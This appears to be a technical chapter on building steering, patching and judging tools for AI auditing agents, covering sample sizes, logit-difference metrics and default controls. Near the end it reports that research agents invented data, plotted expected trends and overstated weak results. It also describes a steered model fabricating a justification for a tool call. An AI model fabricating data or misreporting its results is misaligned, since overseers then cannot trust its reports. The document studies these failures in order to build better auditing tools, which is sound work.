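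Sampled text can also reveal effects that the agent didn't think to look for. A token score covers only words the agent has already chosen, so an agent that has never thought of submarines won't ask for the score of "submarine". It can still discover the effect if submarines turn up in a steered bedtime story.

Sampled text can show how steering changed a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two small reasoning models towards or away from calling a tool. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. With steering towards a tool call, its output mentions the same problem but concludes that the right response is to set the volume to 100, and it calls the tool. A score for the decision would record this change but not the made-up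 justification, which appears only in the text.

In other cases, steering changed the text but not the decision. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on one benchmark, the model often made the call anyway, but the average length of its reasoning in those cases grew from 208 to 477 tokens. An agent that saw only the final decision would have concluded that steering did nothing. A 100-token cap would also have hidden the change, and in most cases would have cut off the reply before the decision.

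### What text hides

Sampled text is a poor way to detect small shifts in probability. If steering raises the probability of a word from 1 to 3 percent, the agent has to read about 770 steered and 770 unsteered replies to detect the change reliably. It can get the same information from the logits after two forward passes, one with steering and one without.

The amount of changed text is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a small effect early in the reply can change everything after it. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so any difference between the two replies comes from the intervention. But even a small effect can still change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

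A changed reply also does not show that the concept behind the vector caused the change, because general damage can produce hesitation, odd claims or a different decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues checked for this by steering with an unrelated direction that separates true from false statements and whose activations had similar norms. This changed none of the models' decisions about tools, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for their results.

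### How many replies an agent needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 percent of normal replies and 30 percent of steered ones. If one reply of each kind is sampled independently, the chance that only the steered one shows the behaviour is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. The table compares this with the chance for a vector that has no effect.

| What one pair shows | Steering raises the rate from 10% to 30% | Steering has no effect (10% in both) |
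|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only in the steered reply | 27% | 9% |
| Behaviour only in the normal reply | 7% | 9% |
| Behaviour in both | 3% | 1% |
| Behaviour in neither | 63% | 81% |

Even though steering triples the rate of the behaviour, the agent will most likely see it in neither reply. A pair in which only the steered reply shows the behaviour is three times as likely when the vector works as when it doesn't, so this result is a reason to investigate further but not much more. In 7 percent of pairs, only the unsteered reply shows the behaviour, which wrongly suggests that the vector doesn't work.

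More pairs help, but slowly. With ten pairs, the behaviour appears in at least one steered reply 97 percent of the time, so the agent will probably notice it, but it also appears in at least one normal reply 65 percent of the time. The steered replies show the behaviour more often than the normal ones in 81 percent of ten-pair experiments, but a useless vector would produce the same result 34 percent of the time.

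The usual standard for a reliable comparison is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, the number of replies needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The formula gives about 62 replies in each group for detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 50 percent would need about 20 in each group, and a rise from 10 to 20 percent about 200.

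Agents that get one pair per call are unlikely to collect this many. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their agents often called a tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary conversation. With that few pairs, an agent can notice a strong effect but can't measure a moderate one.

An agent that wants to know how the target behaves in general should also send 62 different messages once each, rather than one message 62 times. Steered replies to a single question about cooking give little evidence of how the vector affects a discussion of politics, and many AuditBench behaviours appear only in particular situations.

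### Steered text, unsteered text or both

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much each kind of text contributes. Its main experiments used versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, that the researchers had trained to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They steered each model with the average difference between its activations and those of the model it was trained from.

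The target answered 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks, such as a request for a bedtime story about a shy robot. For each prompt, it wrote six steered and six unsteered replies of up to 512 tokens. An investigator, a language model called once with no tools, read the replies and guessed the quirk. A grader given the answer scored the guess from 1 to 5. For each model and layer, the researchers generated 16 sets of replies, gave each set to five investigators and had three graders score every guess, which produced 240 scores.

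For steering at layer 14, they compared four conditions:

| What the investigator read | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered text | 240 | Reference condition |
| Half of each | 120 | Very similar scores |
| Steered text only | 120 | Very similar scores |
| Unsteered text only | 120 | Little sign of the quirk, with one exception |

The exception was the submarine quirk in models trained on synthetic documents, which investigators could often identify from normal text. These models mentioned submarines in only 1 to 2 percent of replies to unrelated prompts, but an investigator reading 120 replies would see one or two mentions, which may be enough to notice.

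The steered text clearly provided most of the information, and the unsteered text added little. This makes sense for quirks like these, because a submarine in a bedtime story is obviously out of place even without a baseline. The baseline matters more for behaviours that ordinary models also show. Most chatbots flatter their users to some extent, so a flattering steered reply is weak evidence without an unsteered reply to compare it with.

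The comparison also suggests that a tool can return less text than the full condition used. Investigators in that condition read up to about 123,000 tokens each, and investigators given half as much text did about as well. But even the smaller sets contained 120 replies, so this is not evidence that a single pair would be enough.

### Judges that compare two replies

A tool can pass the replies to a second language model, the judge, and return its verdict. Esakkiraja and colleagues publish a complete judge prompt for this. The judge sees the user's request, the available tools, both replies with their final actions, and labels that identify the baseline and the steered reply. It has to choose the category that best describes how the steered reply changed:

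- it reaches a different action with fluent, confident reasoning;
- it invents facts or user intentions to justify its action;
- it acknowledges an obstacle and then dismisses it for a weak reason;
- it hedges and reconsiders much more;
- it wavers between actions;
- it shows no meaningful difference.

The instructions tell the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, not to favour a reply for its length, and to choose "no meaningful difference" when the evidence is weak. The judge returns the category and a one-sentence explanation in a fixed format, so a program can count the results and an agent can read the reasons.

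GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged every pair twice, with the order of the replies reversed the second time. Across eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the two judges chose the same category for 62 to 93 of 100 pairs. This is well above chance, although Esakkiraja and colleagues set the chance rate too low. Their figure of 1 in 36 is the chance that both judges choose one particular category. Two judges choosing at random would agree on some category 1 time in 6, and more often if they both favoured the common ones.

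The prompt has two weaknesses that a tool designer should fix. First, it reveals which reply is steered and in which direction, which may bias the judge towards reporting the expected change. Reversing the order doesn't help. A tool could label the replies A and B and include some pairs in which neither is steered, to measure how often the judge reports a difference that steering can't have caused. Second, none of the categories covers broken text. The judge would have to put a repetitive or garbled reply in a category such as wavering, and the agent would misinterpret the damage as indecision.

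Sheshadri and colleagues used another kind of judge to tune their tools. It is given the true hidden behaviour and one output at a time, and it judges whether the output would help an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour. It answers no if the clue is so subtle that a busy auditor would miss it, which is a sensible standard for anything an agent has to read. In a real investigation the true behaviour is unknown. The agent can give the judge its own hypothesis instead, but the judge would then count only clues to behaviours the agent had already thought of.

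Judges' mistakes make effects look smaller. *The Model Organism Lottery* checked its judge of the three quirks against labelled replies. The judge was right about 99 percent of the time for false baking facts and submarines, but only 89 percent for the preference for Italian food, which is more subjective. If a judge with 89 percent accuracy errs equally in both directions, true rates of 10 and 30 percent look like about 19 and 35 percent. The agent would then need about 130 replies in each group instead of 62.

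### Choosing a return format

The table assumes that each reply has 100 tokens and that a full comparison needs 62 pairs.

| Returned to the agent | Approximate tokens | What the agent can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steered reply | 100 | What the target wrote | Whether it would have written the same without steering |
| One pair | 200 | How these two replies differ | Whether the difference is luck |
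| All 62 pairs | 12,400 | Every reply, including topics it didn't expect | Little, but it may miscount or overlook a pattern |
| Two rates from a judge | 30 | Whether the gap is larger than chance would explain | Whether the judge was right |
| Two rates and three pairs | 630 | The gap and a few of the judge's decisions | Rare behaviours missing from the examples |

If a judge reads the replies, their 12,400 tokens stay out of the agent's context, which the agent processes again on every later turn. The judge reads them only once and can be a cheaper model.

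AuditBench already has batch tools for other kinds of sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, guided by an optional hint from the agent, and the target answers each one in at most 128 tokens. The agent gets every prompt with its answer, so the answers alone can total 12,800 tokens in a batch of 100. A steering tool could use the same method to collect pairs across many situations in one call.

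The right format depends on how far the investigation has progressed. At the start, the agent has no hypothesis for a judge to check replies against, so it needs to read a varied batch of perhaps 20 pairs. Once it has a specific hypothesis, such as a bias towards one country, two rates and a few examples are more useful than another batch. The tool should pick the examples at random, because a judge asked for the best ones would return the most striking replies and make a weak effect look strong.

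The agent should also be able to open the full text behind a summary. AuditBench allows this for its transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. One function returns 50 short summaries with scores, and another takes a summary's number and returns the whole conversation. If steered replies could be opened the same way, an agent that doubted a rate of 19 in 62 could read those 19 replies and check whether the judge had counted ordinary politeness as flattery.

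## Returning probabilities and logit differences

Sampled replies suit open-ended behaviour, but many experiments concern a single word. If the prompt is "The capital city of Italy is", the effect of a patch appears directly in the model's scores for the next token. The `run_patching` tool that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent returns this kind of result.

### The run_patching call

The call takes seven arguments. The comments show values for the Italy experiment.

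```python
run_patching(
    source_prompts,                  # ["The capital city of Italy is"]
    counterfactual_prompts,          # ["The capital city of Germany is"]
    token_positions_source,          # one position per source prompt
    token_positions_counterfactual,  # one position per counterfactual prompt
    layer_head_pairs,                # [(9, 8), (10, None)]
    tokens=None,                     # [" Rome", " Berlin"]
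    top_k=10,
)
```

The tool pairs source and counterfactual prompts in order, first with first. In `layer_head_pairs`, `None` again stands for the MLP. The tool returns one formatted string with the probability changes for each component. It covers the tokens listed in `tokens`, or the `top_k` most probable tokens if the agent leaves `tokens` empty.

Each source prompt has to stop right before the word of interest, because the tool returns results only for the next token. The documentation's example call puts a positional argument after keyword arguments, which is a syntax error in Python, so an agent that copies it may waste a call.

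### Logit difference and the share moved

A patching result is easier to interpret when the tool compares two answers. The logit difference is the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another. Suppose the Italy experiment gives these invented logits:

| Run | "Rome" | "Berlin" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy prompt | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Germany prompt | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Italy prompt with the head's output from the Germany prompt | 3 | 4 | −1 |

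The patch moves the difference from 3 to −1. If the head carried everything that distinguishes the two prompts, the difference would have reached −5. The share moved is the distance covered divided by the whole distance:

$$\text{share moved} = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{3 - (-1)}{3 - (-5)} = 0.5$$

A share of 0 means the patch left the preference unchanged, and a share of 1 means the model prefers "Berlin" as strongly as it does on the Germany prompt. The share can also be negative or above 1. A tool should return such values as they are, because the agent can learn from a negative share that the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome".

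The formula becomes unreliable when the model has nearly the same preference on both prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models decide to add a citation, avoids this by using only examples where one run clearly prefers an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and the other clearly prefers a full stop. A tool could apply the same check and return an error when a pair of prompts fails it.

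Many researchers patch in the opposite direction and use a formula that looks almost the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy an activation from the original prompt into the run on the altered prompt, then measure how much of the original preference returns:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

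If a designer used this formula with `run_patching`, a patch that did nothing would score 1, and an agent would mistake the patched head for the most important one in the model. The returned text should therefore name the quantity in full, for example "share moved towards the counterfactual answer".

The logit difference between two answers also excludes effects that shift both logits equally. Suppose a head raises the logits of all capital cities by 2. Patching it could change the probability of "Rome" a lot, but the logit difference between "Rome" and "Berlin" would stay the same, because the head doesn't help the model choose between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly for this reason.

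A tool that reported only whether the top answer changed would lose most of this information. In the example, the answer flips from "Rome" to "Berlin" although the patch moved the logit difference only halfway. If the patch had moved the difference to 0.5, almost a third of the way, the answer would have stayed the same. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), which studies patches along single directions, also prefers the fractional change in logit difference to a count of flipped answers.

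### How probabilities mislead

With only two candidate tokens, the probability of "Rome" depends on the logit difference $D$ alone:

$$p(\text{Rome}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The table shows what happens when four patches each lower the logit difference by 4.

| Logit difference before and after | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in percentage points |
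|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 1.8 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 48 |
| 2 to −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 76 |
| −4 to −8 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.8 |

An agent that saw only the last column would think the third patch was about 40 times as important as the first, but the difference comes entirely from how confident the model was before each patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) similarly warns that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

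The share of the effect that a patch moves also depends on the measure. If "Rome" and "Berlin" were the only tokens in the worked example, the probability of "Rome" would be 0.953 on the Italy prompt, 0.269 after the patch and 0.007 on the Germany prompt. The patch would then have moved 72 percent of the effect measured by probability, compared with 50 percent measured by logit difference.

The agent reported a fall of between 0.08 and 0.16 for head 9 in layer 9, but without the starting probabilities, a reader can't tell whether that effect is large or modest. With two candidates, a fall from 0.97 to 0.87 changes the logit difference by about 1.6, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 changes it by only 0.4.

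Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in sentences about Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda tried to find them by restoring one head at a time in a run on an altered prompt. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 on that prompt, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one of the two, head 10 in layer 11, lowered it by 0.022, which did not stand out from the variation among ordinary heads. Both heads stood out in logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable from it.

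`run_patching` has the same problem with probabilities near 1, because it patches into the original run, where the right answer may already be close to certain. Disabling a head that suppresses "Rome" could raise the logit difference from 4 to 8, but the agent would see the probability rise by only 1.8 percentage points.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Logit difference can't distinguish a targeted change from general damage. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that "Rome" and "Berlin" become equally unlikely, the difference falls from 3 to 0. The formula then gives a share of 3/8, or 38 percent, even though the patch carried no information about Germany.

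The agent can use the log-probability of each answer to distinguish a targeted patch from general damage. A targeted patch makes "Berlin" more probable, while general damage shifts probability from both answers to unrelated words.

KL divergence detects changes anywhere in the output, so it helps when the model has no clear answer to track. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses it because the model under study passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. However, KL divergence doesn't show what changed.

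Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures for every patch, because this takes almost no compute compared with the forward pass, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree. For the worked example, a tool could return about 15 numbers per component: the logits and log-probabilities of both answers in all three runs, the share moved and the KL divergence. For a sweep over many heads, it could return the share moved for every head and all the numbers for the top few.

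### Why a fall does not prove necessity

Haklay and colleagues put a guide to interpreting the results inside the description of `run_patching`. Besides the rule for an unchanged probability, described earlier, it has two rules:

- If the patch raises the probability of the correct token, the component was interfering with the prediction, and removing it would improve performance.
- If the patch lowers that probability, the component was contributing and is "NECESSARY for optimal performance".

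The experiment doesn't fully support the second rule, because a patch adds new information as well as removing the original. In the worked example, the head's Italian output may have added 2 to the logit for "Rome", and its German output may add 2 to the logit for "Berlin". Replacing the Italian output with the German one gives logits of 3 for "Rome" and 4 for "Berlin", so the model answers "Berlin". Removing the Italian output without adding the German one would give 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Berlin", and the model would still answer "Rome". The patch can therefore change the answer even if the model doesn't need the head to answer correctly.

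Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). To separate them, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage to the model's predictions. This constant holds no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 18 percent as much damage as an activation from a randomly chosen prompt, and 11 percent as much as zeros.

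A well-matched second prompt caused much less spoofing. The best constant did 89 percent of the damage done by patching from a copy of the sentence with different names. This supports the agent's instructions, which advise writing new counterfactual prompts instead of reusing the ones provided. But that experiment measured how far the whole prediction moved, whereas a logit difference between "Rome" and "Berlin" includes the full inserted preference for "Berlin", however well the prompts match.

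Other components can also change their behaviour in response to a patch. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another partly made up for it. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70 percent of the lost effect. If an agent ablates a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference, and later heads restore 1.4, the agent sees a fall of only 0.6 and would underestimate the head's usual contribution. The agent also shouldn't call the head necessary, because the model can replace most of what it does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same partial compensation for many individual heads in the later layers of several models.

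The result also depends on the second prompt, so a head could be essential in one experiment and irrelevant in another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that this prompt essentially defines the task being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that handle the language.

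In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the recipient's name. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the giver's name, they found one of these heads using logit difference. They found all three with almost every method they tried when they instead altered the first mention of the giver's name and the recipient's name.

Necessity is also a different question from sufficiency, which the agent can test by swapping the two lists of prompts. The call then puts the head's Italian output into the Germany run and shows whether this is enough to bring back "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two directions can disagree, using simple circuits with two heads:

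| Circuit | Germany activation into Italy run | Italy activation into Germany run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both heads | Patching either head breaks the answer | Neither head alone restores it |
| Either head is enough | Neither patch alone breaks the answer | Either head restores it |

An agent that patches in only one direction can therefore miss both heads. The guide doesn't mention the reverse experiment.

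### Putting rules in a tool description

Agents can easily get the sign of an effect wrong, and a guide prevents this by defining the effect as patched probability minus clean probability. Reports from different runs are also easier to compare because every agent that uses the tool sees the same advice. The rule for an unchanged probability is especially useful because it lists two explanations and instructs the agent to distinguish them with other counterfactual prompts.

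A mistake in the guide affects every run, and an agent with a faulty rule can make the same error for every head in a circuit. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls in their main experiments, and the system prompt repeats the rules about rising and falling probabilities.

The guide also counts a patch as having "no effect" only if the change is exactly zero. A real patch almost always changes a probability at least slightly, so unless the tool rounds its output, nearly every component counts as either necessary or harmful. For example, a component would count as necessary if patching it lowered the probability by 0.0001.

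A guide can also limit the explanations an agent considers. This one tells the agent to test whether an activation stores "semantic identity" or "structural position", and the agent used almost the same terms in its conclusion about head 9 in layer 9. The guide may have encouraged the agent to choose between these two options even though its failed patches supported neither. The system prompt mentions another possibility, that a patch may insert an irrelevant activation and just disable the head, but the agent doesn't discuss it in its conclusion.

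A safer description would tell the agent what the result supports and what to do next:

A fall in the logit difference means that, for this pair of prompts, the model's choice depends on something that differs between the two activations. It does not show that the model needs this component. An agent can test that by replacing the component's output with its average over many prompts. It can then repeat the patch with other counterfactual prompts and in the opposite direction.

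The designer would also have to add the averaging option that `run_patching` lacks.

### Answers longer than one token

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that almost all work of this kind uses tasks with single-token answers. Many real answers are longer. "San Francisco" and "San Diego", for example, both begin with "San", so their logit difference for the next token is zero whatever the patch does. Numbers can have the same problem when the tokenizer splits them into several tokens.

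A tool can score the whole answer instead. It adds the answer to the prompt, runs the model and sums the log-probability of each answer token given the ones before it:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The difference $S(a) - S(b)$ between two answers then replaces the logit difference, and the formula for the share moved stays the same. For "San Francisco" and "San Diego", the scores for "San" cancel, so the comparison depends on "Francisco" and "Diego". *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this method to study how models read values from bar charts.

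This still measures only the answers the experimenter supplies. The patched model might be more likely to write "a city in California" than any of them, and neither score would show it. A designer also has to decide whether the patch stays at its original position in the prompt or applies to the answer tokens too.

### Tokens the agent names and lists of top tokens

Naming tokens lets the agent measure small changes in the probabilities of answers it already has in mind, while a list of top tokens can reveal answers it didn't expect. A `run_patching` call can't return both, because filling in `tokens` turns off the list. If the agent names "Rome" and "Berlin" and the patch makes the model answer "Vienna", the agent sees both probabilities fall but can't tell from the output that "Vienna" replaced them.

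The tool could return both the KL divergence and a list of token probabilities. The list could contain the tokens that contribute most to the divergence instead of the most probable ones. If $p_i$ is a token's probability before the patch and $q_i$ is its probability after, the token contributes $q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$. A token that rises from 0.1 to 2 percent contributes 0.06 and would probably make the list even if it ranks thirtieth by probability, while a token that stays at 5 percent contributes nothing. Tokens that lose probability contribute negative amounts, so the tool should list the largest positive and negative contributions.

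Some mistakes in naming tokens also produce no error. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Rome" with and without a leading space, and an agent that leaves out the space could track a token the model doesn't normally produce after "is". A name can also be more than one token, like "New York", which appears in an example in the logit lens tool's documentation. The tool should convert each name itself and include the exact token it scored in the returned text.

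### Attribution patching

Exact patching is quick for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but slow for the neurons of a large model, which can have tens of thousands in one layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each activation changes.

Write $a$ for a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ for its activation on the second prompt, and $M$ for the score, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect is:

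$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ for every component. The tool therefore needs only that pass and the stored activations from both prompts.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose an activation is a single number, the patch raises it by 4, and the logit difference initially falls by 0.5 per unit. The estimate is then −2. If the fall gets steeper, the true effect could be −4, and an agent relying on the estimate would underestimate it by half.

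*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of such errors come from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the nonlinear function at the patched neuron. The curvature of the whole network, meaning how fast the gradient changes, was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it worse.

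Their correction uses the curvature of the whole network, $H$, along the direction of the patch, $\delta = a' - a$:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

In the example, the curvature is a constant −0.25, so the correction is ½ × (−0.25) × 4² = −2, which brings the estimate to the true value of −4. A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one.

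The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Recipient's name" refers to sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient's name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recipient's name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
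| Pythia 410M, recipient's name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The corrections work well for names in two of these models but poorly for factual recall, where the error after five steps was still between 32 and 64 percent across the five models tested. Those tests replaced one word of the prompt with a random token, so matched prompts like the Italy and Germany pair might give better estimates. Even so, an agent studying capitals should not treat attribution patching estimates as measurements.

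These errors can hide important heads. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on the recipient's name, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. An agent that followed up on only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

To flag doubtful estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In the single-number example, the ratio is 2/2, or 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40 percent of all components, most of which did not have errors that large.

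Exact patches are a better way for an agent's tool to check the estimates than the correction or the warning score, which each take one forward and two backward passes per component. An exact patch takes one forward pass once the tool has stored the second prompt's activations. The tool can rank all the components with attribution patching and then patch a generous number of the highest-ranked ones exactly. In GPT-2 small, exact patches on the top 40 heads would have included the head that attribution patching ranked 27th.

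Exact patches can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a varied sample of components exactly, then add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. This works when most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. On Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

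The gain was larger when they learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, which removed 75 to 79 percent of the error in effects averaged over many factual prompts. But this method takes up to a few thousand prompts before it saves more computation than it uses, and Haklay and colleagues gave their agent only 20 per task, so the single-prompt version suits an agent better. With either version, the returned text should label each number as exact or estimated so the agent can identify which results it still has to check.

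### Questions for numbers and questions for text

Probabilities and logit differences suit questions with a small set of possible answers that the agent can name in advance. An agent can use them to compare 144 heads on the same prompt, to see whether a patch favours "Berlin" or "Vienna", or to detect an effect too small to change the model's answer. Generated text is better for the open-ended behaviours discussed earlier, such as flattery or a hidden goal.

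In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) wanted to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards more supportive replies. To choose where to steer, they wrote short prompts that a single word could complete. One example is a remark about floods destroying villages followed by "That's", which a supportive speaker might complete with "devastating". Attribution patching on these prompts pointed to layer 2 and the last 15 token positions.

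The researchers also generated full replies and asked three people to rate each from 1 to 5, because a higher score for "devastating" doesn't show that a whole reply is supportive. Replies steered at the chosen place averaged 3.53 overall, compared with 2.54 without steering and 2.76 when the researchers added the vector at every layer and position. Steering everywhere is also a much stronger intervention, so the gap between 3.53 and 2.76 doesn't prove that attribution patching found the best place. An agent could test that by adding the same vector at one other layer and comparing the replies.

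## Controls, budgets and records built into the call

An agent can read too much into results even when the tool returns the right numbers. Goodfire found that its research agents lean towards optimism. They mistake bugs for discoveries, and when a bug or a blocked download holds up an experiment, they sometimes invent data and plot the trend they expected to find. They also make weak results sound better than they are, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 (F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) "meaningful signal", or by building a write-up around the one input in 100 that worked.

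In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code. They tested it on 20 projects by agents and 10 by people. More than 90 percent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusions. A project counted as failing a check if it failed in any one of three evaluation runs, which is a strict standard.

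The design of a call can make some of these errors harder to commit, though it can't make an agent sceptical. If the software runs controls automatically and logs every attempt, the agent can't skip the controls or hide its failed attempts.

### Controls that run by default

Suppose an agent adds a vector and the target's output changes. A steering tool can run five comparisons before it returns anything.

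| Control | What the tool runs | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | The same prompts without the vector | The output would have been the same anyway |
| Random directions | Several random vectors that disturb the model equally | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Reversed vector | The same vector, subtracted | The output moves the same way for either sign |
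| Another concept | A vector for a different concept, built the same way | The effect comes from something the two concepts share |
| Coherence check | A judge reads several steered texts | The vector has broken the model |

AuditBench already supplies the baseline by pairing every steered reply with a normal one.

One random direction isn't enough as a control, because it can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random direction lowered the share of outputs in a "social" category by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The vector under study had much larger effects, but a weaker vector could have looked better or worse than it was, depending on which random direction the tool drew.

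Purely random vectors can also be too weak a control, because most of them may have little effect on later layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests a stronger control, the difference between the model's activations at two random positions in ordinary chat text, which probably lies among the directions the model uses. In a test of how much particular directions mattered to the model's predictions, the effects of these differences were small, but larger than those of purely random vectors.

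Reversing the steering vector revealed a problem in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026). Raj steered four chat models in both directions, and a language model rated their replies from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, as expected. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. An agent that had only added the vector would have reported that it increases hallucination, and missed that subtracting it has the same effect.

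For the fourth control, a vector for an unrelated concept such as baseball is better than nothing, but one for a neighbouring concept is a much harder test. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting three models for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, whereas the vectors moved both scores alike. At the larger of two strengths, between a twentieth and a third of the matched replies were identical word for word.

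The ethics vectors did not separate because Xu and Sun built each one from the contrast between "apply this framework" and a neutral instruction, so both mostly represented a request to apply some framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, did separate. A baseline and random directions would not have exposed this problem, so the call should accept a neighbouring concept as an argument.

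*Narrow Finetuning* accepts a steering strength if a judge finds at least eight of ten steered texts coherent, and it tells the judge to ignore whether the texts are true. This check catches gibberish but does not show whether steering has made the model less capable. Raj chose strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points, yet accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by about 10 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

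### SteerCheck: giving every direction the same dose

A random direction is a fair control only if it disturbs the model as much as the real vector does. Equal length doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be sensitive to one direction and nearly indifferent to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match directions by their effect on unrelated text instead. If $c$ is the strength and $v$ the direction, the dose is the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions on neutral prompts:

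$$\kappa = \text{average over neutral prompts } x \text{ of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

For small interventions, the dose, measured here as divergence, grows with the square of the strength. Suppose that at a strength of 1 the real vector gives a divergence of 0.4 and a random vector of the same length gives 0.025, so the real vector has 16 times the dose. Using a strength of 0.5 for the real vector and 2 for the random one would bring both to 0.1.

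The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose neutral prompts that don't overlap with the behaviour under test, and fix the dose. Luo and colleagues used a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 over 16 tokens.
2. Search for the strength that gives this dose, separately for the real vector and every random one. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so nobody can tune a strength to improve the result.
3. Measure the behaviour for every direction, and record how closely each one points the same way as the real vector.
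4. If some controls reuse the data behind the real vector, check how much of that vector they still contain.
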